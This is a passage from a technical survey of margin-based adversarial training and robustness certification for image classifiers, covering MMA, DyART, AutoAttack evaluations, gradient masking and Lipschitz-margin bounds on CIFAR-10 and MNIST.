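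MMA's update leaves out the denominator, which is the slope of the logit margin at the boundary point. If that slope is 1 for one image and 4 for another, the same change in scores moves the first image's boundary four times as far. Gradient ascent on the average distance would therefore give the first image four times the weight, but MMA weights the two equally. Xu and colleagues object that MMA therefore doesn't properly follow the gradient of the distance. The direction is still right for each image, but the relative weights of the images are wrong.

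MMA also drops an image from the boundary term once its estimated distance exceeds a cap, much as the hinge loss of Elsayed and colleagues does. Without the cap, training would keep pushing the boundary away from images that are already safe, leaving others less safe.

Ding and colleagues also prove a theorem about adversarial training with a fixed budget ε. They define the loss as the negative of the logit margin, so that it is zero on the boundary, and consider an update that lowers the highest loss within ε of an image whose current distance to the boundary is d.

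- If ε = d, the distance must increase. The worst loss within d was zero and is now negative, so no boundary point remains within d.
- If ε < d, only a lower bound on the distance is sure to increase. The boundary itself may come closer, though not closer than ε.
- If ε > d, only an upper bound is sure to increase. The network could make the mistakes at distance ε less severe while the boundary moves towards the image.

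In the last case, an update could lower the worst loss within distance 4 from 10 to 8 and still move the boundary from distance 2 to distance 1. This may partly explain why Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found in 2015 that fine-tuning on DeepFool's perturbations worked, but not when the perturbations were doubled or tripled. Their successful version was already close to MMA, with DeepFool in place of PGD and no cap. The theorem doesn't establish how often a fixed budget does harm in practice, and PGD training shows that a fixed budget can work very well.

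Ding and colleagues tested MMA on MNIST and CIFAR-10 under both the l2 and l-infinity norms. According to Yan and colleagues, the most accurate MMA network in the first version of the MMA paper classified 89.4% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with about 95.8% for ordinary training. They attribute the drop to averaging distances, as in their toy example, but PGD training also lowers clean accuracy, and it doesn't average distances. MMA adds the search along the line to PGD training, and this search needs extra forward passes but no extra gradients.

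Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues tried a similar recipe with SuperDeepFool, their more accurate successor to DeepFool. They trained a WRN-28-10 on clean CIFAR-10 images for 200 epochs, then fine-tuned it for 60 more on SuperDeepFool's examples, allowing the attack six iterations and perturbations with an l2 norm of at most 2.6. Its clean accuracy was 90.8%, compared with 89.0% for a network trained on examples from DDN, and minimum-norm attacks needed larger perturbations to fool it. Under AutoAttack, its accuracy was about eight percentage points higher than the DDN-trained network's at an l-infinity budget of 8/255, but less than one point higher at an l2 budget of 0.5. The larger gain in l-infinity is unexpected because the training used l2 perturbations, and we can't explain it by comparing only two networks.

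### DyART: watching the boundary move

Xu and colleagues first used the derivative of the distance to measure how training moves the boundary. Multiplying this derivative by a training method's weight update gives the speed at which the boundary moves away from each image. A negative speed means that the boundary is approaching the image.

They measured these speeds for PGD training on CIFAR-10, using FAB to find the boundary points. They took two partly trained ResNet-18 networks, one with ordinary training and no robustness and one with 42% robust accuracy under PGD, and applied a single update to each with 10-step PGD at 8/255. Among correctly classified images closer to the boundary than 8/255, the speed was negative for 28.8% on the first network and 29.4% on the second. The update had been computed on those very images. (The measurement covers one update on one batch per network, so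 it doesn't show that the same images keep losing ground over a whole training run.)

Such conflicts arise because all images share the same weights. In the earlier classifier w·x with w = (0, 1), the positive examples (2, 1) and (−1, 0.5) lie at distances 1 and 0.5 from the boundary. The derivatives of these distances with respect to w are (2, 0) and (−1, 0), so tilting the boundary away from one example brings it towards the other. The derivatives add up to (1, 0), so a small step in that direction moves the boundary away from the example that is already farther and towards the nearer one.

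Dynamics-Aware Robust Training (DyART) tries to resolve these conflicts in favour of the nearer image. To the ordinary cross-entropy on clean images, it adds a cost for each distance R:

cost = exp(−αR) / α if R is below r₀, and 0 otherwise

The derivative of this loss is −exp(−αR), so nearer examples get more weight. With α = 2 in the two-example case, the weights are 0.14 for the farther example and 0.37 for the nearer one. The weighted sum is about (−0.10, 0), so the boundary now moves away from the nearer example.

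On CIFAR-10, where Xu and colleagues set α = 3 and r₀ = 16/255, the exponential produces only a weak preference. The weight is 1 for an image on the boundary and exp(−3 × 16/255) ≈ 0.83 for one at the cut-off, so the exponential can make one image outweigh another by a factor of at most about 1.2. In Deep Defense, the corresponding factor was easily ten or more. Most of DyART's selection on CIFAR-10 must therefore come from the cut-off and from the denominator of the derivative, which gives more weight to images where the scores change slowly at the boundary.

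Finding x̂ exactly with FAB requires one gradient per class at every step. DyART reduces this to a single gradient by replacing the highest rival score with a smooth maximum over all the rival scores zⱼ:

(1/β) · ln(sum of exp(βzⱼ))

The smooth maximum is never lower than the true one, so the resulting "soft" boundary lies between the image and the real boundary, and the distance to it is a lower bound on R. With ten classes and β = 5, as in the experiments, the logit margin on the soft boundary is at most ln 9 / 5 ≈ 0.44. The old problem with scale partly returns, because multiplying all the scores by ten moves the soft boundary outwards, just as raising β to 50 would, and leaves the real one in place. The incentive to scale up the scores is limited, because the soft boundary can never pass the real one.

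The distance to the soft boundary exists only for images that the network classifies correctly by at least a small margin. DyART therefore begins with ten epochs of ordinary training. After that, each update takes a batch, searches for the nearest soft boundary point of every eligible image with 20 iterations of an adapted FAB, and applies the formula for the derivative. One iteration takes about as long as one PGD step, so the search takes about twice as long as the 10-step PGD in the experiment on boundary speeds.

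In the same one-update test on the network without robustness, DyART reduced the share of images within 4/255 of the boundary that had negative speeds, meaning they lost distance, from 29.2% to 15.3%.

### How the methods compare on CIFAR-10

Two other methods, both from 2021, change adversarial training only by weighting each image according to an estimate of its distance to the boundary. GAIRAT counts the PGD steps needed to change the network's prediction for an image and gives more weight to images that need fewer. MAIL gives more weight to images with a smaller logit margin. Neither quantity measures distance well. The number of steps is coarse and depends on the path the attack takes, and the logit margin depends on the slope of the scores as well as on where the boundary is.

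Xu and colleagues trained a WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10 with each of these methods and tested the networks with AutoAttack in l-infinity. For MAIL, they combined its example weights with TRADES. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The last column is the area under each accuracy curve, with straight lines between the tested budgets. It approximates the mean distance, in units of 1/255, if misclassified images count as 0 and distances above 16/255 count as 16/255.

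| Training | Clean | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 | Mean distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 85.7 | 79.1 | 71.2 | 53.2 | 32.9 | 16.1 | 8.3 |
| TRADES | 82.9 | 77.7 | 70.7 | 54.3 | 36.7 | 21.6 | 8.6 |
| MMA | 83.2 | 74.2 | 64.4 | 44.0 | 26.5 | 13.8 | 7.3 |
| GAIRAT | 86.6 | 76.7 | 64.6 | 38.2 | 19.0 | 7.6 | 6.8 |
| MAIL | 84.0 | 77.7 | 69.1 | 50.1 | 31.6 | 17.0 | 8.1 |
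| DyART | 85.6 | 79.2 | 71.7 | 54.7 | 35.7 | 20.8 | 8.6 |

DyART beat plain adversarial training at every budget, by 1.5 percentage points at 8/255, with the same clean accuracy. It led TRADES by only 0.4 points at 8/255 and trailed it at the two largest budgets. Its clearest advantage over TRADES was in clean accuracy, which was 2.6 points higher.

The result for MMA is surprising, because MMA aims most directly at the average distance but ended up with a smaller average than training at a fixed budget. Xu and colleagues were testing a competitor to their own method, and they chose every method's settings for the best accuracy at 8/255, which may not suit MMA. Still, MMA trailed adversarial training by five to nine points at all budgets from 2/255 to 12/255, and a poor choice of cap alone seems unlikely to explain all of that. GAIRAT did even worse than MMA at every budget from 8/255 up.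 Its weights favour the images that PGD fools soonest, and in this test they lowered accuracy at 8/255 by 15 points compared with no weights.

Xu and colleagues also trained a ResNet-18 on Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet. Of the four methods they tested, DyART had the highest clean accuracy (49.7%) and the highest robust accuracy at 8/255 (18.0%), compared with 48.1% and 16.5% for adversarial training. With extra CIFAR-10 images from a generative model, the WRN-28-10 reached 63.9% robust accuracy at 8/255 and 93.7% clean accuracy. The nine-point gain from the extra data is far larger than any difference between DyART and the better methods in the table.

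*Mind Your Margin and Boundary* (2026) applies the idea of concentrating on the closest examples to dataset distillation, which compresses a training set into a small number of synthetic images. It argues that the smallest margin in the training set determines robust error, and it prioritises adversarial examples with small margins. The method evaluates the margin within a fixed perturbation budget, so this margin is not a distance. *Does simple trump complex?* (2025) considers the distance itself. It groups MMA, DyART and the one-step loss of Elsayed and colleagues with TRADES as methods that maximise the margin, although TRADES never computes a distance.

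## How much of the gain survives stronger attacks?

Researchers used DeepFool, FGSM or PGD to measure many of the gains described so far. These attacks follow the network's gradients, which training can change without moving the decision boundary. The measured distance or accuracy then rises, although the nearest adversarial examples are as close as before. Such changes have less effect on some of the attacks in AutoAttack. When researchers repeated the tests with AutoAttack, some of the gains shrank by a few percentage points and others disappeared.

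### Saturated losses

PGD usually follows the gradient of the cross-entropy loss. Croce and Hein give a formula for this gradient that can be rearranged as

gradient of the loss = sum over the rival classes of pᵢ · ∇(zᵢ − z_y)

where z_y is the score of the true class, zᵢ is the score of a rival and pᵢ is the probability that the network assigns to that rival. With scores of 12, 7 and 1, the rivals' probabilities are about 0.007 and 0.00002. If all the scores are ten times larger, the larger of these probabilities falls to about 2 × 10⁻²², and the computed gradient can round to zero. On the CIFAR-10 defence where Croce and Hein found this problem, PGD with cross-entropy left 79.7% accuracy, while PGD with a loss unaffected by scale left 41.2%.

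Saturation also occurs in networks with no defence. In *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods*, Lee and Chandrakasan (2020) attacked a small, ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network with an l-infinity budget of 4/255. The network kept 28.7% accuracy under FGSM and 6.3% under PGD. They then attacked the surviving images again, using the loss for the second most likely class, which is not close to zero. Accuracy fell to 9.9% and 0.1%, respectively.

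Some training settings only increase the number of steps an attack needs. A WRN-28 trained with very strong weight decay kept 7.1% accuracy against five steps of PGD, but less than 0.1% against 100 steps. Without weight decay, the same network kept 0.12% against five steps.

### Why DeepFool's distance can be too large

Inflated scores do not distort DeepFool's distance estimate, because DeepFool uses the scores directly and divides out their scale. However, the estimate becomes inaccurate when the gradient is small near the image and large farther away.

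Suppose the logit margin is 2 at the image and falls by 2 per unit of distance. The boundary is 1 unit away, and the linearised distance is also 1. Suppose training then changes the rate of fall to 0.5 per unit over the first half unit and 3.5 per unit after that. The logit margin is 1.75 after half a unit and still reaches zero at 1, but the linearised distance is now 2/0.5 = 4. DeepFool steps 4 units, finds that the label has changed and returns 4. A training loss based on either estimate would improve, even though the boundary is still 1 unit away.

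Searching back along DeepFool's line would give the right distance here, but it would not help if the gradient pointed away from the nearest boundary, which can happen even when the gradient is large. *Imbalanced Gradients* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2020) describes one cause. The gradient of the logit margin combines the gradients of the true class's score and the highest rival score. If these pull an attack in opposite directions, the attack follows the larger one, which may lead it the wrong way.

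In a one-dimensional example, an input at x = 0 has a true-class score of 4 and a rival score of 1, and an attack may move it by at most 2. As x increases, the true score at first falls by 3 per unit and the rival's by 1, so the gap shrinks by 2 per unit and an attack that tries to shrink it moves right. Beyond x = 0.5, where the gap is 2, it shrinks by only 0.1 per unit, so it is still 1.85 at x = 2 and the attack fails. To the left, the rival's score climbs steeply and overtakes the true score at x = −1. An attack that only tried to raise the rival's score would have gone left and succeeded. DeepFool moves right by 3/2 = 1.5, then by 1.9/0.1 = 19, and returns a distance of about 20.5 instead of the true distance of 1.

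Ma and colleagues built an attack for this case. Its first 20 steps either raise the rival's score or lower the true class's, and the remaining 80 raise the rival's score relative to the true class's. They used it to test label smoothing, which trains a network to give some probability to every wrong class. Adding label smoothing to adversarial training raised CIFAR-10 accuracy under PGD from 45.3% to 51.2%, but this improvement was an artefact, because accuracy under the new attack went from 44.7% to 44.5%.

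They argue that MMA, which trains on boundary points, has a similar effect because it pushes away whichever boundary is nearest. The boundaries of the rival classes end up at similar distances, so the network gives these classes similar scores. Their experiments isolated this effect for label smoothing but not for MMA. However, MMA was one of six defences out of 17 on which their attack beat the best other single attack by more than two percentage points.

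### What each part of AutoAttack adds

AutoAttack counts an image as robust only if all four of its attacks fail. The first, APGD-CE, is a version of PGD that starts with a step of twice the budget. When progress stalls, it halves the step and returns to the best point found so far. It keeps PGD's cross-entropy loss, so saturation can still stop it.

The second attack replaces cross-entropy with the difference of logits ratio:

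loss = −(true score − highest rival score) / (highest score − third-highest score)

For scores of 12, 7 and 1, this is −5/11, or about −0.45, and multiplying all the scores by ten leaves it unchanged. AutoAttack uses a slightly different version that targets up to nine rival classes, one at a time. Targeting matters more for MMA than for ordinary adversarial training. It lowered the accuracy of an MMA network from 50.3% to 41.7%, and that of the network of Mądry and colleagues from 46.0% to 44.3%. This fits the claim that MMA gives the rival classes similar scores, because similar scores give an untargeted attack little indication of which class to aim for.

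FAB, also run against one rival class at a time, searches for the nearest boundary rather than the highest loss, so it can succeed on images where loss-based attacks fail. On one defence, accuracy was 33.6% under the ratio attack and 31.2% under FAB, but the network classified only 29.4% of the images correctly under all four attacks.

Square Attack uses only the network's scores, making random changes to the image and keeping those that help, so it is the only attack in the set that misleading gradients cannot stop. On a defence by Xiao and colleagues, FAB found no adversarial examples and accuracy stayed at 79.3%, while Square Attack reduced it to 20.4%. DeepFool uses the same linearisation as FAB and would probably have failed too.

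Each attack does badly on some network. In Croce and Hein's tests of AutoAttack's four attacks, APGD-CE fell as much as 89 percentage points behind the best of the four, Square Attack as much as 70, and FAB as much as 59. The ratio attack was never more than 12 points behind. AutoAttack can still miss adversarial examples, but when Ma and colleagues replaced two of its parts with their own attacks, the accuracy of the MMA network fell only from 41.5% to 41.3%.

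### Published claims under later tests

Croce and Hein evaluated several methods from earlier sections, and the table lists their AutoAttack results beside the published figures. All values are percentages on CIFAR-10 at an l-infinity budget of 8/255. JARN trains a network so that its input gradients resemble natural images.

| Method | Clean accuracy | Published robust accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
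| Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | 87.1 | 47.0 | 44.0 |
| MMA | 84.4 | 47.2 | 41.4 |
| CURE, smaller network | 80.4 | 36.3 | 33.7 |
| CURE, larger network | 83.1 | 41.4 | 38.5 |
| LLR | 86.3 | 52.8 | 52.8 |
| JARN | 93.8 | 15.5 | 0.3 |

Most of the robustness from the curvature penalties CURE and LLR survives stronger attacks. LLR was the only one of 49 networks whose published robust accuracy AutoAttack did not lower. MMA's published robust accuracy matched that of adversarial training, but under AutoAttack MMA was 2.6 points behind. In l2, at a budget of 0.5, AutoAttack lowered MMA's accuracy only from the published 66.2% to 66.1%, but a network with ordinary adversarial training and early stopping reached 67.7%. JARN casts doubt on the idea that image-like gradients cause robustness, since it was trained to have such gradients and kept almost no accuracy under attack.

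Methods that weight images by an estimate of distance did worse. *Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training* (2020) introduced GAIRAT and reported that it had a lower error on adversarial test images than standard adversarial training. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021) retrained the network on CIFAR-10 alone and multiplied its scores by ten before computing the attack's loss. GAIRAT's accuracy under 20-step PGD was 43.9%, compared with the published 53.8%. The same multiplication weakened PGD against a network trained with standard adversarial training, whose accuracy rose from 46.7% to 52.6%.

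Hitaj and colleagues attribute the result to gradient masking. This looks like the reverse of saturation, because larger scores help the attack, and the formula for the loss gradient suggests why. Suppose the nearest of nine rival classes has a score of 1 and the other eight have 0. The nearest then gets about a quarter of the total weight in the gradient, so PGD moves partly toward the other eight. When the scores are multiplied by ten, the nearest gets more than 99.9%.

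In the AutoAttack comparison by Xu and colleagues, GAIRAT also scored well below standard adversarial training. *Probabilistic Margins for Instance Reweighting in Adversarial Training* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) introduced MAIL. In the same comparison, TRADES combined with MAIL scored lower than TRADES alone.

Kanai, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2022), in *One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training*, found the same pattern on a ResNet-18. They tested GAIRAT, MAIL, MMA and MART, another method that emphasises difficult images. Almost all of these methods did better than adversarial training under PGD and APGD-CE, but did worse when each image was tested with the attack most effective against it.

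To find out why, they plotted the logit margins of attacked training images. Adversarial training produced two groups, difficult images with margins near zero and easy images with large margins. The weighted methods lowered the margins of easy images without raising those of difficult ones, which left a single group near zero. This evidence is indirect because a logit margin is not a distance, but it agrees with the lower accuracy under AutoAttack.

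Kanai and colleagues instead changed the loss for difficult images. Their one-vs-the-rest loss raises the true class's score and separately lowers the score of each other class. They prove that, in a simplified model where training moves the scores directly, this loss eventually produces logit margins twice as large as cross-entropy does, whatever weights the two losses have. Networks trained with it also did better under AutoAttack than those trained with the weighted methods or standard adversarial training. This suggests that the weighted methods failed because of the weighting, not because they prioritized images near the boundary.

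### Taking a margin loss apart

In *Does simple trump complex?* (2025), Brooks, Davel and Mouton tried to find out which parts of a distance-based loss produce robustness. They started from the one-step loss of Elsayed and colleagues and added parts of DyART, which trains on boundary points. They used a VGG-16, an older and fairly small convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

They simplified both methods. Their version of the one-step loss considered only the highest-scoring rival and left out the hidden layers. Their version of DyART left out generated training images and the averaging of weights during training. They searched over settings such as the learning rate and used PGD on validation images to decide when to stop training. The table shows the most robust network from each search, as judged by APGD-CE, with accuracy in per cent. "Burn-in" means initial ordinary training, and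 λ is the weight of the distance term relative to cross-entropy.

| Training | Clean | APGD-CE | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.2 | 0 | 0 |
| One-step loss (λ = 25) | 87.4 | 14.3 | 0 |
| with burn-in | 86.4 | 27.6 | 0 |
| with burn-in and exponential cost, λ = 25 | 85.2 | 26.8 | 0 |
| with burn-in and exponential cost, λ = 1000 | 83.6 | 49.3 | 0.13 |
| with distances from FAB | 85.2 | 5.4 | 0 |
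| with distances from FAB and the soft boundary | 85.3 | 25.7 | 0 |
| DyART | 72.8 | 33.5 | 33.2 |

Under APGD-CE alone, the fifth network would have ranked far above DyART. Under AutoAttack, it lost almost all of its apparent robustness at this budget, while DyART lost only 0.3 points. The most likely explanation is inflated scores. The one-step loss treats the gradient norm as constant during each update, which encourages larger scores, and raising λ from 25 to 1000 makes this pressure 40 times stronger relative to cross-entropy.

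Brooks and colleagues conclude that burn-in and the exponential cost help. But their evidence is accuracy under APGD-CE, and when networks have 0% accuracy under AutoAttack, differences in that measure may reflect only how hard it is for APGD-CE to find their adversarial examples. Choosing networks by their accuracy under PGD and APGD-CE also favours those on which these attacks miss adversarial examples. Even under APGD-CE, adding the exponential cost at λ = 25 slightly lowered accuracy, and the later jump came with the larger λ. Xu and colleagues' tests also suggest that DyART does not need the exponential, since removing it changed accuracy under AutoAttack from 54.7% to 54.8%.

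A model can score 0% at 8/255 even if training increased the distance to the boundary from 1/255 to 4/255 for every image. Tests at smaller budgets, or distances measured with a strong minimum-norm attack, would show whether the one-step loss changed this distance.

Their most interesting conclusion is that training needs an accurate derivative of the distance more than an accurate estimate of the distance itself. In theory, this makes sense because the hinge in the one-step loss has the same slope for every image closer than the target distance. A better estimate can change which images are below the target, but unless the derivative also changes, each image below it still moves the weights in the same direction. DyART changes the derivative by taking it at the boundary point.

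Under the l-infinity norm, the gradient at the nearest boundary point should be close to zero for every pixel that has changed by less than the full distance. Xu and colleagues also report that this condition is rarely met after the 20 search steps DyART uses, yet training on the resulting points still works, so DyART evidently doesn't need the exact nearest point.

No run changes the derivative alone. DyART also differs from the run with FAB and the soft boundary in its cost function and value of λ. Brooks and colleagues say in their results that they "suspect" the derivative is responsible, but in their conclusions they present this as a finding. Their other DyART network, the one with the highest clean accuracy, was 18.8% accurate under APGD-CE and 0.01% accurate under AutoAttack, so using the correct formula is not enough to prevent gradient masking.

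Ordinary adversarial training produces robustness without computing the derivative of the distance, so that derivative is not necessary. Adversarial training does, however, update the weights using points away from the original image, which the one-step loss does not. Gradient penalties with double backpropagation include the effect of the weights on the input gradient, which the one-step loss also omits. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues' ImageNet results show that this can produce robustness that survives AutoAttack. A more direct test would keep the one-step estimate but differentiate its denominator too. If the network then withstood AutoAttack, the added derivative would be the likely reason.

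The study tested only VGG-16 networks and trained none of them with standard adversarial training, so it can't show whether DyART works better than that method on this architecture. DyART's 33.2% is far below the 54.7% that Xu and colleagues reported for a WRN-28-10, but the networks and training procedures differ too much for this to count as a failed replication.

### The loss compared with data and network size

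RobustBench ranks complete networks, so a high rank can come from extra data, a larger network or longer training as well as from the loss. The table separates these effects as far as the available comparisons allow. The figures are changes in AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, in percentage points.

| Change | Method | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training replaced by DyART | — | +1.5 |
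| TRADES replaced by DyART | — | +0.4 |
| Larger network | CURE | +4.8 |
| Batch instead of group normalisation, with a longer schedule | Standard adversarial training | +6.9 |
| Batch instead of group normalisation, with a longer schedule | DyART | +4.7 |
| 10 million generated images, with longer training | DyART | +9.2 |

The first two rows and the last three come from Xu and colleagues' experiments on a WRN-28-10, and the CURE row comes from Croce and Hein's tests. Switching between common types of normalisation layer, which rescale the values inside a network, along with changing the number of epochs, had several times the effect of replacing standard adversarial training with DyART.

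The last row overstates the effect of the images, because training also lasted 1,200 epochs instead of 200. The benefit was 11.0 points at a budget of 4/255 but only 2.1 at 16/255, so the extra data and training mostly helped against small perturbations. Xu and colleagues did not train a network with another loss on the same generated images, so we cannot tell from their 63.9% result how much DyART contributed. They also trained for fewer epochs than the recipes they followed and did not retune their settings, which may have lowered the result.

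DyART's small advantage over TRADES also depends on its settings. With a cut-off distance of 20/255 instead of 16/255 and a smaller λ, one DyART network came within 0.04 points of TRADES at 4/255 and 8/255 and beat it at the other three budgets. Its clean accuracy was 1.6 points higher. This is a modest improvement in the trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness, but DyART trains more slowly. In Xu and colleagues' timings on a ResNet-18, one training update took 1,171 milliseconds with DyART, 573 with TRADES and 531 with standard adversarial training.

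## When can a lower limit on the distance be proved?

A certified radius is a proven lower bound on the input margin, so no later attack can succeed with a smaller perturbation. Exact solvers can prove such bounds for small networks. For larger networks, a Lipschitz constant converts the logit margin into a certified radius after a single forward pass.

### The certificate

Suppose the list of all the network's scores has an l2 Lipschitz constant L. A perturbation δ then moves this list by a distance s of at most L‖δ‖. The logit margin is one score minus another, so it falls most when the true class's score drops by s/√2 and the rival's rises by s/√2. The margin then falls by √2·s. If m is the logit margin at the input, no perturbation smaller than the following radius can change the label:

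certified radius = m / (√2 · L)

Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) prove this in *Lipschitz-Margin Training* and build a training method on it. With m = 2 and L = 4, the certified radius is 2/(4√2) ≈ 0.354. If the input gradient of the logit margin has norm 4 at the image, the linearised distance is 2/4 = 0.5.

Like DeepFool's formula, this one divides the logit margin by a slope, but it uses a slope that the scores can't exceed anywhere instead of the slope at the current point. The factor √2 appears because L limits all the scores jointly. If K is a Lipschitz constant for the logit margin itself, the radius is m/K. In *Lipschitz Thinking*, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) give the version for other norms, in which √2 becomes 2 for l-infinity and 1 for l1.

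A certificate proves that the network's label stays the same within the certified radius, whether or not that label is correct. Certified accuracy at radius ε is therefore the fraction of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and whose certified radius is at least ε. It is a lower bound on the true robust accuracy.

### How loose the bound is

The quickest way to get L is to multiply the Lipschitz constants of the layers. The constant of a weight matrix is its spectral norm, and that of a ReLU layer is 1. But the product can be far larger than the network's true constant. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the opposite. Each layer has a constant of 2, so the product is 4. Together, however, they return the input unchanged, so the true constant is 1, and the certified radius is a quarter of what the true constant would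 give.

Errors in the layers' constants also multiply. Luo and colleagues point out that some earlier work used a constant of 1 for the sigmoid function, when the correct value is 1/4. In a network with three sigmoid layers, that mistake makes the certified radius 64 times too small.

Tsuzuku and colleagues measured how much each stage contributes to the gap between the certified radius and the distance that DeepFool finds in a small MNIST network. The table gives the factor lost at each stage. They estimated the steepest slopes by searching for large gradients, so the factors are approximate.

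| Source of the gap | Ordinary training | Lipschitz-margin training |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplying the layers' constants instead of using the steepest slope anywhere | 39.9 | 1.42 |
| Using the steepest slope anywhere instead of the steepest near the image | 1.13 | 1.02 |
| Using the steepest slope near the image instead of DeepFool's distance | 1.82 | 1.15 |

For the ordinary network, the median certified radius was 0.012 and the median DeepFool distance was 0.97, about 80 times larger. Most of this gap came from multiplying the layers' constants. Even with a perfect local slope, the DeepFool distance would have been 1.82 times the certified radius, partly because the certificate is calculated by assuming the steepest slope all the way to the boundary. DeepFool's distances may also be too large, in which case the certificates are somewhat tighter than these factors suggest.

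### Bounds for the neighbourhood of one image

A classifier can be flat around the data and steep only between classes. A global Lipschitz constant then reflects the steep parts, even for an image far from them. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, avoid this by using the steepest slope within a distance R of the image. Let K(R) be the largest dual norm of the gradient of the logit margin in that neighbourhood. For two classes,

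certified radius = the largest value, over all R, of min(m / K(R), R)

The radius can't exceed R because K(R) says nothing about slopes farther away. With more classes, the method computes m/K(R) for each rival and takes the smallest. The two toy classifiers from the start of the report show the improvement over a global slope:

| Logit margin | Input | True distance | Linearised distance | Global bound | Local bound |
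|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x² − 1 | 3 | 2 | 1.33 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| √x − 1 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2.47 |

For √x − 1, the slope at a distance R from x = 4 towards the boundary is 1/(2√(4 − R)), so m/K(R) is 2√(4 − R). This equals R when R is about 2.47. The global bound is much smaller because it uses the slope at x = 0.25, on the far side of the boundary.

For a linear classifier, the local bound equals the true distance. Hein and Andriushchenko also derived the bound for networks with one hidden layer, where their local limits on the slope were up to eight times smaller than global ones. The amount of computation grows quickly with more layers, because the method has to follow almost every path through the network.

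Their theorem also motivates the cross-Lipschitz penalty, which adds up the squared norms of the differences between the classes' score gradients at the training images. But the theorem depends on the largest such difference in a whole neighbourhood of each image. A small penalty therefore doesn't prove a lower limit on the distance, which still has to be calculated separately.

CLEVER, which Weng and colleagues proposed in 2018, estimates K(R) for larger networks from the gradients at many random points near the image. It uses extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, to extrapolate from the largest gradients. The samples can miss a small steep region, so the estimate does not prove a lower limit on the distance.

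For example, suppose the logit margin is 1 and falls by 1 per unit of distance, except between distances 0.10 and 0.11, where it falls by 80 per unit. The true distance to the boundary is 0.21. If we sample 100 random points within distance 1 on either side of the input, there is about a 60% chance that none of them lands in the steep part. Every sampled slope is then 1, and the estimated distance is 1. Gradient masking makes the overestimate worse. A network that first rounds its pixel values has a zero gradient almost everywhere, so the estimate can be infinite even if the boundary is close. Goodfellow raised this objection to CLEVER in 2018.

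Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein instead used the fact that a ReLU network is exactly linear until one of its units switches on or off. The distance to the point where a unit switches is the size of the unit's input divided by the dual norm of that input's gradient. This is the formula for the linearised distance, with the hidden unit's input in place of the logit margin. The smallest of these distances is the distance to the edge of the linear region. If the linearised decision boundary is nearer than the edge, its distance is the exact input margin. Otherwise, the distance to the edge is a certified radius.

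The earlier example with logit margin x − max(0, 2 − x) shows the second case. At x = 3, the unit switches at distance 1 and the linearised distance is 3, so the certified radius is 1. The true distance is 2. Ordinary networks have many units and therefore small linear regions, so these certificates are small. Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein add a training penalty that pushes both the edges of the linear region and the decision boundary away from each image, up to chosen target distances.

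### Lipschitz-margin training

Tsuzuku and colleagues instead use the global bound during training. To train for a certified radius of c, they add √2·c·L to the score of every wrong class before applying the usual loss. With m = 2, L = 4 and c = 0.5, they add 2.83, so the margin in the loss is −0.83. The image counts as misclassified during training until its certified radius reaches 0.5.

Scaling up the scores doesn't help such an image, because if all the scores double, L doubles too, and the margin in the loss falls to −1.66. The derivative also passes through L, so training directly reduces the denominator, which the one-step loss of Elsayed and colleagues treats as constant. The extra computation is about the same as adding one image to each batch.

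On the MNIST network, this raised the median certified radius from 0.012 to 1.02. That is slightly more than the 0.97 at which DeepFool typically fooled the ordinary network. Much of the gain came from a tighter bound, as the table above shows, so the certified radius grew far more than the actual distance to the boundary.

The method gave much weaker guarantees on a 16-layer network for photographs of house numbers, where the certified radius exceeded 0.029 for just over half of the images. It raised accuracy under the Carlini–Wagner attack at an l2 size of 0.5 from 21.0% to 55.1%, while clean accuracy fell from 98.3% to 96.4%. The attack thus failed on most images at a distance about 17 times the typical certified radius. A modified network had a median certified radius above 0.08, but its clean accuracy was only 86%.

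When c is very large, a constant function becomes the best solution because it has L = 0 and never changes its label, even though it ignores the image. Tsuzuku and colleagues describe their training as an interpolation between an ordinary, very uneven function and a constant one.

### Networks with a Lipschitz constant of one

If every layer has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, so does the whole network, and the certified radius is at least m/√2. Most designs use orthogonal weight matrices, which preserve the length of every vector, so no layer stretches a direction that a later layer shrinks. This removes the looseness seen in the two-layer example.

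Parseval networks (2017) add a penalty that pulls each weight matrix towards orthogonality but doesn't guarantee it. Later designs guarantee it by construction. One takes an unrestricted matrix θ and uses exp(θ − θᵀ) as the weights, where exp is the matrix exponential and θᵀ is θ with its rows and columns swapped. In two dimensions this always gives a rotation. The weights stay orthogonal however gradient descent changes θ, so the layer keeps its Lipschitz constant of 1.

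The choice of nonlinear units also affects the logit margin. A ReLU turns (3, −2) into (3, 0), which is shorter, while taking absolute values gives (3, 2), which has the same length. Repeated shrinking makes the scores vary less with the input and leaves a smaller logit margin to certify, so many of these networks use absolute values or units that sort their inputs. In the ideal case with two classes, the gradient of the logit margin has norm 1 all the way to the boundary, and the linearised distance, the bound m/K and the true distance are equal.

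Brau and colleagues compare two networks on one CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary ResNet-56 had a logit margin of 10.2, which fell to zero within an l2 distance of about 0.07. A one-Lipschitz network was guaranteed to keep its prediction within a distance of 0.24. The certified radius of such a network is its logit margin divided by a fixed constant, so training can enlarge the radius only by raising the margin. To certify a radius of ε, training with the usual losses aims for a margin of at least √2·ε, as Lipschitz-margin training does with L = 1.

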